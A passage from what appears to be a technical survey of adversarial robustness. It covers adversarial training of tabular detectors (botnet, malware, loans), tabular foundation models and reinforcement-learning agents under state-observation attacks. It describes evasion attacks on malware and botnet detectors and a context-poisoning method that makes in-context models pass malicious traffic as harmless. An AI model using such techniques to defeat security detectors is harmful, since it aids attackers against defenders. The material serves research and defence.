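| Malware, AIMED | 90.60 / 76.25 | 90.60 / 76.83 (PGD) | 91.20 / 95.24 |

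Adversarial training on unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, protected the botnet detectors completely, the text classifiers partly and the malware detector hardly at all. On the botnet data, it also reduced performance on clean inputs less than training on realistic examples did.

The researchers attacked only botnet records, so a detector that called all traffic malicious would also score 100% on the botnet test. The AUC on Neris barely fell, which means the network still ranks records well. But the AUC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, so it can't show how many legitimate records the hardened detector flags.

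Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect of adversarial fine-tuning on clean-text performance negligible, though training on DeepWordBug lowered the tweet classifier's score by almost four points. Even the best text models remained vulnerable to attack, and the film-review classifier still failed on most PWWS examples after training on realistic adversarial examples.

The malware result shows that an attack can satisfy every written rule and still miss most of what a real attacker would do. Every MoEvA2 example obeyed the rules the researchers had extracted for program files, yet retraining on these examples left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly below the undefended model's. MoEvA2 had changed only the fields that count how often each byte occurs in the file, while AIMED also changed many fields describing which system functions the program imports.

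Adding more unrealistic examples did not help. The researchers quadrupled them for text and malware, and robust accuracy stayed below the level reached by training on realistic examples. They conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they will never help in larger ones. A fourfold increase in two domains is weak evidence for such a general claim, but trying a small number first is still practical advice because it takes few resources.

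### Does similarity predict protection?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what the two kinds of attack do to the same original. Cosine similarity measures whether the changes point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Their other measure, aggressiveness, is the size of the change relative to the distance from the original to the nearest real example of the target class:

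$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

They argue that training on easily computed adversarial examples helps when these examples move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. The table shows their measurements and the protection gained from the easily computed examples, as a share of the gain from training on realistic ones.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the realistic gain |
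|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 48% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Botnet Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Botnet Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Botnet Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The explanation distinguishes malware from the other datasets but doesn't account for the differences among them. On both measures, the easily computed examples match the realistic ones more closely for tweets than for Neris, yet training on them achieved about a third of the possible gain on tweets and all of it on Neris. The researchers call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive because the scores differ by at most 0.41, but on Neris and Virut, FENCE moves records about four times as far as PGD.

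The malware score of 42.26 is also doubtful as a typical value. The published table lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02, and a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. Scores that can't be negative can't average 0.02 over some 1,500 files and vary that much, so the 629.34 almost certainly belongs to AIMED. In that case, a few extreme files account for most of AIMED's average.

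Two other observations in the paper fit the results better. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both changed the same field most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. If a detector has one main weakness, almost any attack will exploit it, and training on that attack will repair it. In the text data, TextFooler's examples were spread much more widely than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug left many of them uncovered. However, both observations came after the results, and the three domains also differ in model type and hardening method, which could have contributed.

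A real test of whether similarity predicts protection would measure similarity on a new dataset, predict the protection, and only then train. It would need few realistic examples, and fifty AIMED files take less than 40 minutes to make. A measure that predicted protection could therefore save a defender days of computation.

### Loans and network traffic

Simonetto and colleagues used the more computationally demanding approach of retraining on feasible examples. Starting from their undefended loan and botnet networks, they attacked training records that each network classified correctly, kept the altered version of each record that the network misclassified most confidently, and retrained on the original and altered records together. Training records could move an L2 distance of at most 0.05 for loans and 1.0 for botnet traffic, while the attacker could move test records four times as far.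 The table gives attack success rates, so lower values are better for the defender.

| Defence | Loans, C-PGD | Loans, MoEvA2 | Botnet, MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% | 100% |
| Retraining on C-PGD examples | 8.78% | 94.90% | not run |
| Retraining on MoEvA2 examples | 2.70% | 85.20% | 0.80% |
| Added fields | 0.00% | 80.43% | 0.00% |

A different defence adds a yes/no field for pairs of important fields. The added field is 1 when exactly one of the two is above its average, and a rule requires it to stay consistent with them. An attacker who moves one of the pair across its average must then flip the added field too, which may push the model's score back. Performance on clean inputs stayed similar. Combining this defence with retraining lowered MoEvA2's success rate on loans to about 77%.

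Retraining almost eliminated the attack on botnet traffic but barely reduced it on loans. Budget size doesn't explain the gap, because the botnet attacker had the larger budget, about 15% of the largest possible distance between two records, compared with 3% for the loan attacker.

Class overlap is a more plausible cause. The original botnet network had an AUC above 0.99, while the loan network had an AUC of 0.72. If borrowers who repay and borrowers who default often have similar records, many records lie close to the decision boundary, and a small change is enough to move them across it.

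The length of the search may matter as much. MoEvA2 reached 84% success after 12 generations on the undefended loan network, but needed 100 on the defended ones. The botnet attack was slow even before retraining, with only 12.92% success after 100 generations. If retraining slowed it by the same factor, 1,000 generations would achieve roughly what 120 did before. Most of the fall to 0.80% could then be due to a slower attack, and only a much longer search would show how much of the protection lasts.

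Class balance could also contribute. Botnet records make up 0.74% of about 143,000 training records, or roughly 1,060. Adding one altered copy of each would double the class and might make the network more likely to classify any traffic as malicious. Simonetto and colleagues don't report the retrained networks' scores on clean data, and those scores would help to settle this.

The random forest results are hard to explain by the data alone. Retraining cut MoEvA2's success rate on the loan forest from 41.51% to 3.90%, a far larger drop than on the loan network. The rate fell from 5.41% to 4.67% on the botnet forest, from 39.30% to 37.69% on the malware forest and from 31.89% to 22.14% on the phishing address forest.

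### Five architectures under the same attack

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared more than 200 models on loans, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, intensive care records and malware. They trained five neural-network designs with and without adversarial training and attacked them with CAA, using an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 generations of MoEvA2. Both accuracies below cover only the class the attacker wants to disguise, such as defaulted loans.

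| Data and network | Ordinary training, clean / robust | Adversarial training, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 / 7.9 | 73.9 / 70.3 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 / 0.0 | 69.5 / 63.0 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 / 2.4 | 65.5 / 10.4 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 / 53.6 | 15.6 / 12.1 |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 / 40.8 | 95.1 / 94.0 |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 / 10.8 | 95.2 / 56.2 |
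| Phishing, STG | 93.3 / 58.0 | 94.3 / 90.0 |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5 / 60.9 | 78.0 / 66.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.8 / 5.3 | 98.4 / 58.4 |

These results weaken the case that class overlap makes loan classifiers impossible to defend. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on loan data from 7.9% to 70.3%. The comparison with the 2021 result is loose, because the loan data here have 28 fields instead of 47 and the networks differ. But training on fresh adversarial examples throughout, instead of one fixed set, may well account for much of the difference.

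Adversarial training can also severely degrade a model. STG's clean accuracy on loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet no longer identified any bad loans. The paper's claim that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in every case is wrong for both models.

A rise in clean accuracy can be misleading too. TabNet's rose from 79.8% to 98.4% on intensive care records, but this accuracy is the share of deaths that the network correctly predicted. A network that predicted death for everyone would score 100%, with or without an attack. Only 8.6% of patients in the records died, so even a modest shift towards predicting death could produce many false alarms.

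All five malware models had a robust accuracy of at least 92% even without adversarial training, but this covers only attacks on the numerical record. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training a malware detector on attacks of this kind had not improved it, and that AIMED, which edits real programs, could still get past it.

The benchmark also tests whether synthetic data improves adversarial training. Five generators learned the distribution of each dataset and produced a hundred times as many records as the original. A sixth method, Cutmix, combines half the fields of one record with half the fields of another from the same class. Across 20 combinations of dataset and network, adversarial training without synthetic data was best in only four, while Cutmix was best in seven. On phishing addresses with an L2 budget of 5, ten times the usual one, TabNet kept more than 40% robust accuracy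 with synthetic data but fell to zero without it.

Clean accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a robust model when the candidates have had only ordinary training. On loans, its correlation with robust accuracy was 0.15 for these models, compared with 0.76 after adversarial training.

### Training against what an attacker would pay

Kireev and colleagues also train models against their utility-bounded attacker, who demands a margin τ of gain over cost. If the gain g(x) stays the same however the attacker disguises a given transaction, that demand becomes a separate cost budget for each example:

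$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$$

The budget ε(x) replaces the fixed distance limit in the min-max objective, so the inner search covers feasible records x′ that cost no more than ε(x). With τ = 0, the budget is $2,000 for a $2,000 fraud and $200 for a $200 fraud. Training with a uniform budget of $200 would leave out the more expensive disguises that are worthwhile only for the larger fraud.

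In their experiments on three datasets, defences that treated every example as equally important could weaken a model against attackers who value some successes more than others. Defences built for profit-seeking attackers worked well against both those attackers and attackers with a fixed cost budget.

The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attacks when they cost that little also withstands them when they cost more. But a bound that is far too low would make the model defend against attacks nobody would pay for, possibly harming honest customers.

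### Defending models that learn from context

Tabular foundation models change what there is to train. These are large networks that developers train in advance on synthetic tables. To classify a new record, the user supplies a set of labelled records, called the context, and the model predicts the new record's label from them without changing its parameters.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compared two ways to harden them. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the parameters on altered records. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the parameters alone and alters the context:

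1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the selected records in one part while the other four serve as context.
3. Put the altered records back with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the remaining parts, then reshuffle and repeat for up to 20 epochs.

Each attack starts again from the original record, so repeated rounds can't push a record beyond the defence budget, an L2 distance of 0.3. The test attacker had a budget of 0.5. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy against CAA, again only on the attacked class. Both defences used CAA to generate their adversarial examples.

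| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuning | Altered context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 59.7 / 9.0 | 62.7 / 12.0 | 60.4 / 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 97.1 / 25.2 | 97.2 / 31.2 | 96.2 / 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 70.7 / 30.8 | 73.3 / 31.1 | 70.7 / 51.5 |
| TabICL, loans | 59.6 / 10.2 | 54.4 / 20.4 | 60.3 / 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7 / 20.2 | 96.6 / 22.6 | 97.3 / 75.6 |
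| TabICL, intensive care | 75.5 / 30.5 | 71.6 / 32.2 | 76.2 / 54.7 |

Altering the context worked much better than fine-tuning in every row. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on their context than on their parameters when they adapt to a new task. They tested fine-tuning with a single, very small initial learning rate, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

They also report clean results on the whole test set, which include the false alarms that accuracy on one class leaves out. With an altered context, TabICL's overall accuracy on intensive care records fell from 83.6% to 81.5%. Of the patients it predicted would die, 29.4% did, down from 32.2%. Both drops are small compared with the gain in robustness.

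The choice of training attack strongly affected robustness. When CAPGD generated the altered context for TabPFNv2 on phishing addresses, the model kept 94.7% accuracy under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Testing only against CAPGD would have made the model look almost fully robust.

The best conventional networks still did better after adversarial training. TabTransformer reached 69.9% robust accuracy on loans with 74.5% clean accuracy, and TabNet reached 91.8% robust accuracy on phishing addresses. But TabNet failed completely on loans, while the foundation models improved on all three datasets. Djilani and colleagues also prove that their procedure converges under certain assumptions, meaning that the context eventually stops changing. This doesn't guarantee that the final context is robust.

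Their attacker can read the context but not change it. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also let the attacker change the context in tests on network traffic. They gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL 2,000 labelled records as context and altered ten of them, setting a few fields to an extreme value and labelling the records harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified malicious traffic with the same extreme values as harmless 95.9% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time. Even with 20% of the context poisoned, both models kept more than 99.8% accuracy on ordinary traffic, so a check on clean accuracy would not have exposed the attack.

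Nassiri and colleagues tested no defences, but they recommend checking where context records come from and whether their labels are right. In-context adversarial training makes these checks harder because it deliberately fills the context with records that match no real case. A defender using it would have to keep the original records and a log of every alteration to tell their own changes from an attacker's.

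## What changes when decisions come in sequence

A successful attack on a loan classifier produces one wrong label. When a policy makes decisions in sequence, one altered input can lead to many bad decisions later, or do almost no harm if the policy corrects itself at the next step.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the SA-MDP by adding an adversary to an ordinary Markov decision process. For every state s there is a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the policy in place of s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one of them. Each step then has four parts:

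1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy observes ν(s) and draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment moves on from s, not from ν(s), with the usual probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

A car that steers by a false GPS reading still turns at its true location, so it may hit a wall that would not be in its path if the reading were correct.

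B(s) is usually a small neighbourhood, such as all points within an L-infinity distance ε of s. By definition, though, B(s) can be any set, so it can instead contain the inputs that a constraint set allows, and the theorems below still hold.

In a partially observable process, errors in the observations follow fixed probabilities. The SA-MDP adversary instead picks whichever error hurts the policy most. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary's perturbation function ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. The fast gradient sign method fits this assumption because it always produces the same perturbation for the same input to a frozen network, but an attacker who keeps count of earlier attacks does not fit it.

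### A planned attack on three states

Consider an invented robot that works at a bench next to a staircase. If it falls to the floor below, it can't climb back. It has three actions, with these rewards:

| True state | Hold | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 1, stays | 0.5, bumps the wall and stays | 0.8, moves to the stairs |
| Stairs | 0.5, stays | 1, returns to the bench | 0, falls to the floor |
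| Floor | 0, stays | 0, stays | 0, stays |

The trained policy holds at the bench and goes left at the stairs. Its action on the floor doesn't matter, but it happens to go right there. With γ = 0.9, its value is 10 from both the bench and the stairs.

Suppose the adversary can show any of the three states in place of any other. At the bench, showing the stairs makes the robot go left, and showing the floor makes it go right. A classifier-style attacker picks the worst action at this step, which is left, because it lowers the reward by 0.5 and right lowers it by only 0.2. If the attacker repeats this forever, the attack success rate per step is 100%, but the robot still earns 0.5 a step and its return falls only from 10 to 5.

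An attacker who uses the policy's Q values does no better. Going left is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 and going right is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so left still looks worse for the robot. The stairs look safe because the Q values are calculated as if nobody interferes after this step.

A planning attacker shows the robot the floor at the bench, and the robot goes right and earns 0.8. At the stairs, the attacker shows it the floor again, and the robot goes right and falls, ending with a return of 0.8. The attacker does less damage at the first step to make the fall possible at the second. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls the step-by-step kind of attack myopic and draws the same contrast with an adversary that leads the agent into a trap.

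### The best attack is itself a policy

There is a systematic way to find such a plan. Hold the policy fixed and look at the problem from the adversary's side. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy and the environment then merge into one ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary is the decision-maker:

- Its state is the true state s.
- Its action is the state â that it shows.
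- Its transition probabilities are the environment's, averaged over what the policy does when it sees â: the sum over a of π(a | â) p(s′ | s, a).
- Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Showing anything outside B(s) earns a penalty so large that the best adversary never does it.

The optimal policy of this new process is the optimal adversary. Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem, and the standard theory carries over. Under the usual conditions a best adversary exists, and it doesn't need to randomise. The value that the agent keeps under it, written Ṽ, satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over what the adversary may show:

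$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a\mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the true answer, because each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ. For the robot, the calculation starts from the values without an attack, which are 10 at the bench, 10 at the stairs and 0 on the floor. In the first round, the bench drops to 9.5, the value the Q-based attacker chooses, and the stairs drop to 0. In the second round, the bench drops to min(9.55, 9.05, 0.8) = 0.8. Further rounds change nothing.

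Realistic tasks have too many states to list, so the adversary has to be learned too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. The algorithm clips the perturbation to the budget, and the agent acts on the result. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and a standard reinforcement-learning method updates the adversary. This requires no gradients from the agent, but it does require running the agent through a great many episodes, so only someone with a copy of the agent and a simulator can use it as a black-box attack.

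Images make this much harder. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) describes a Pong agent whose input is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so an adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. Sun and colleagues split the job in their attack, PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which action the victim should take, and an "actor" uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that provokes this action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has few options to choose from. If the victim chooses its actions at random from a distribution, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director yields an optimal adversary. The proof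 assumes that the actor solves its part exactly, but in practice the actor only finds an approximate solution.

The table shows the average reward Sun and colleagues report for undefended agents on four simulated walking and running tasks. The attacker could change every number in the observation by up to ε at every step.

| Task and ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary (2021) | PA-AD |
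|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

MAD searches for the observation that changes the action most, as an attack on a classifier would. Robust Sarsa first learns the policy's Q function by observing the policy run, then perturbs the observation to induce the action with the lowest Q value. The two attacks on the right plan ahead, and they are the strongest in all four tasks, followed by Robust Sarsa and then MAD. The kind of failure also differs on Ant and HalfCheetah, where earlier strong attacks made the robot stop and the learned adversary made it run the wrong way.

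The damage from a perturbed observation depends on how bad the resulting action is in the agent's true state. An older attack aimed at the wrong quantity by searching for a low-value state to show the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, it did less damage than random noise on Walker and HalfCheetah.

An adversary that can plan over many steps does more damage than a one-step attack only if it learns to plan well. On Pong, with a per-step L-infinity budget of 0.0002 on pixels between 0 and 1, the one-step attack of Huang and colleagues cut one agent's score from 21 to −10. The adversary of the 2021 paper, trained directly on the images, cut it only to 20. PA-AD, trained for the same number of steps, cut it to −21, the lowest possible score. As with the earlier Atari results, the attacker would have to alter the frame after its conversion to 8 bits.

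An attacker need not aim to minimise the agent's reward. Tretschk and colleagues put a small perturbation network in front of fixed Pong agents and trained it with a new reward, given when the ball hit the centre fifth of the opponent's line. The perturbations made the agents play for this new goal without any change to their parameters.

### Why the best defence may not exist

A fixed policy always has a worst adversary, but there may be no policy that does best in every state against its own worst adversary. The appendix of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives a different three-state process, with γ = 0.99. The states form a circle, and in each one the policy can stay or move to the next. Moving earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and staying earns 1 in the other two. The adversary may show the policy any state in place of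 the true one.

| Policy | Value without attack (states 1, 2, 3) | Value under the best adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

The first policy is optimal without an attack but becomes worthless under one, because the adversary can always show it a state that calls for the opposite action. The other three ignore their observations, so false ones can't hurt them.

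Two theorems follow from this example, both about memoryless policies, whose action depends only on the current observation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomized one. Theorem 3 states that this fails in some SA-MDPs. In the example, no deterministic policy matches the coin toss in all three states. Theorem 4 states that some SA-MDPs have no memoryless policy that is optimal under its own worst adversary.

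The proof of Theorem 4 depends on defining an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, so the agent would always have to stay when it sees either of them. The policy would also have to earn something from state 1, so the agent would sometimes have to move on when it sees state 1. But then the adversary can show state 1 to an agent in state 2 or 3, and the policy no longer earns 100 there. The theorem doesn't rule out a good policy for a known starting state. If every episode begins in state 2, for example, "always stay" earns the maximum under any attack.

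Memory can make an agent more robust. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that once the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable process, where the best policy generally depends on the history of observations and actions. They illustrate this on a grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary may shift the agent's displayed position by one cell. The agent used an exact table of best moves instead of a neural network, but the adversary still made it walk into a trap repeatedly. The weakness therefore lies partly in the policy itself, not only in the network that computes it. A policy that also used the history, stored in a controller with eight internal states, reached almost perfect reward against the same adversary. But they computed that controller for one fixed adversary, and an attacker who knows about it could train a new adversary against it.

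### How much value an attack can remove

Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage. Their Theorem 5 compares V, the policy's value without an attack, with Ṽ, its value under the best adversary:

$$\max_{s}\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\} \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max_{s,a,s'}|R(s,a,s')|$$

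D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. If no allowed observation changes the policy's action probabilities much, an adversary cannot reduce the policy's value much.

The constant is large, though. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, α is 182, but no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.055. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 and the distance must be below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy such as the robot's, the distance is 1 if any allowed observation changes an action, and the bound at γ = 0.9 is then 182, compared with a true loss of 9.2. The constant has a squared term because decisions come in sequence. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects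 how many steps the adversary can interfere with, and the other reflects how long each interference affects the agent's rewards.

The theorem is more useful as a guide for training than as a guarantee, and several defences for reinforcement-learning agents work by keeping this distance small.

### Errors that spread and errors that fade

Suppose that under attack a policy has a 5% chance of taking a wrong action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, over an eight-question questionnaire, and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, over 20 steps. The same 95% robust accuracy would be excellent for a classifier, which makes only one decision per input.

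Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because an attacker chooses where they occur. The damage also depends on more than the number of errors. The robot loses at most 0.5 from one wrong action at the bench, no matter how many correct actions follow, but it loses 9.2 from two wrong actions in a particular order.

The second of those errors depended on what the policy does in a state it had no reason to learn about. An agent that learns from its own experience mostly visits the states that its own actions lead to. In other states, its outputs are untested by-products of training, like the robot's "right" on the floor. An attack that pushes the agent into those states therefore tends to make it behave worse, and its next mistakes may need little or no further perturbation.

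Many errors fade over time. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain this by comparing attacks on actions with attacks on observations. If an attacker alters only an agent's action, the agent sees where it has ended up and tends to correct the disturbance at the next step. If its observations are also false, the agent doesn't see the disturbance and so doesn't correct it. Correction can fail even with true observations. In the simpler of their two navigation tasks, a learned adversary that altered only the actions still brought the agent to the attacker's goal more often than the agent reached its own.

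Changing an agent's action may also do little harm, because another action may be almost as good. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2025) gives the example of a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. An attack that spread its perturbation evenly over all the robot's inputs made it stray a little and come close to some hazards, but the robot still reached the goal with near-optimal reward. An attack that put most of the same perturbation budget on the inputs for what lay in front of the robot made it run into hazards and never reach the goal. This is one illustrated task, but it shows why counting changed actions overstates some attacks and understates others.

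An episode recovers when the harm is reversible, later observations are true, and enough steps remain. In a video game, later observations are often true without any intervention because each frame replaces the last, but in a questionnaire a false answer stays in the record.

### Budgets for a whole episode

Most published attacks limit the perturbation at each step separately, so the attacker can change every observation by up to ε. Over a 1,000-step episode this allows a thousand perturbations, which is reasonable for a compromised sensor but much too generous for an attacker who risks detection each time.

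When a budget limits how many steps an attacker may perturb in an episode, or how much it may change in total, the attacker must also choose when to act. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong et al., 2017) proposes a method for choosing the steps. On five Atari games, its strategically timed attack lowered the reward as much as attacking every frame, while perturbing a quarter as many frames. Its "enchanting" attack, which uses a series of perturbations to steer the agent to a state picked in advance, succeeded more than 70% of the time.

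An adversary with an episode budget has to remember how much it has left, which breaks the SA-MDP's assumption that ν depends only on the current state. Including the remaining budget in the adversary's state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. For the robot at the bench, the best attack lowers the return from 10 to 9.5 with one false observation and to 0.8 with two. A third lowers it no further. This policy would have looked very robust in a test that allowed only one false observation per episode.

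*Temporally coupled* limits restrict how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) limits the size of each perturbation to the usual ε and the change between successive perturbations to ε̄. If ε is 0.1 and ε̄ is 0.02, the error in a sensor reading needs five steps to grow from zero to its full size and ten to swing from +0.1 to −0.1. A perturbation that jumps from one extreme to the other at every step is easy to notice and hard to produce physically, so this limit rules out many implausible attacks that a per-step budget allows.

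Limiting how fast a perturbation can change doesn't necessarily remove the damaging attacks. Suppose the robot's places are numbered 1 to 3, from the bench to the floor, and the gap between the true and the displayed place can change by at most one per step. The attacker can no longer show the floor straight away, since that is a gap of two. It shows the stairs first, and the robot bumps into the wall and earns 0.5. Then it shows the floor, and the attack continues as before, one step late. The return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22, compared with 0.8 without the limit.

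For a questionnaire, the natural coupling between steps is stricter. The SA-MDP adversary chooses the whole displayed state anew at every step, so it could show "never smoked" when the policy chooses the third question and "smokes daily" when it chooses the fifth. A patient can't do that, because the form keeps the first answer. The adversary's state therefore has to include every false answer already given, and each new one has to be consistent with them. This rules out many attacks, and a patient who wants a particular outcome has to choose the first lie with the later questions in mind.

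## Robust training and certified bounds for reinforcement-learning agents

Adversarial training made many classifiers more robust, so researchers tried it on agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* tested this by attacking the agents' observations while they learned and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The agents controlled simulated robots and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while and then shifts it slightly towards the actions that turned out better than expected.

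The table gives average returns on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The attacker could change each scaled input by up to 0.075 at every step. MAD and Robust Sarsa are the two attacks that did less damage to undefended agents than learned adversaries did.

| Training | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Attacks in half of the training steps | 174 | 42 | 49 | 42 |
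| Attacks in every training step | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Smoothness penalty, noisy gradient search | 3,523 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,403 |
| Smoothness penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |

Adversarial training left the agent unable to hop even without an attack. Clean returns also fell on the other two robots, from 4,620 to −11 and −113 on Walker and from 5,271 to 234 and 141 on Humanoid.

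### Why the classifier recipe fails

A classifier trains on a fixed dataset, so doing badly on one batch of altered loan records does not make the next batch less informative. An agent produces its own training data by acting. If an attack makes it fall over at the third step, it collects data about falling and never reaches the states that better actions would lead to.

An altered observation also has no reliable label. An altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, but an agent may see the same false observation in two states that need different actions. For example, the robot should hold in one of its two locations, the bench and the staircase, and go left in the other, but an adversary can show it the floor in both.

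Strong attacks can also destroy the learning signal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If an attack wipes out the agent's observations on the bridge, the agent almost always falls, whatever it has learned. Every policy then earns about the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. If there is a detour, the agent can learn to take it from attacks near the bridge, but if the bridge is the only route, the attack has to stay weak enough for the agent to cross.

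The choice of training attack probably worsened the results in the PPO tests. The attack showed the agent low-value states, a misdirected method that did less damage than random noise in two of the 2021 tests. That could explain why the trained agents weren't robust, but not why they failed without an attack.

The collapse was less complete for agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns one fixed action for each state. With attacks at every training step, the clean return on Hopper fell from 3,302 to 973 and the return under the strongest attack from 606 to 24. The results for attacks at half of the steps are hard to use because their clean returns and standard deviations are identical to the undefended agents' in all five tasks, which looks like a copying error.

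### Penalising unstable actions

The last two rows of the Hopper table come from a different approach. Theorem 5 limits the damage an attack can do if no allowed observation changes the policy's action probabilities much, so Zhang and colleagues penalise such changes during training. A PPO policy for a robot outputs an average action μ(s) and adds Gaussian noise to it. The penalty measures how far an altered observation can move that average:

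$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top} C^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

C is the covariance matrix of the noise. For a one-dimensional action with a noise variance of 0.04, the penalty is 0.125 if an observation moves the average action by 0.1, and 0.5 if it moves it by 0.2. Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

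The agent still acts on true observations while it learns, and the attack is used only to compute the penalty. The training data are therefore as good as in ordinary training, which is probably why these agents didn't collapse.

A gradient search for the worst ŝ can't start at s, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. One solution adds random noise to each gradient step. The other, convex relaxation, replaces each non-linear unit of the network with simple upper and lower bounds and calculates an upper bound on the penalty that holds for every observation in B(s). Lowering this bound also limits the true penalty.

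A deep Q-network (DQN), the usual agent for Atari games, takes the action with the highest Q value, so the penalty compares Q values instead. Suppose the agent moves up because "up" scores 5.0 and "stay" scores 4.8. If the worst allowed frame changes these to 4.6 and 4.9, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty falls as the score for "up" rises relative to "stay", and stops falling once "up" leads by a small margin.

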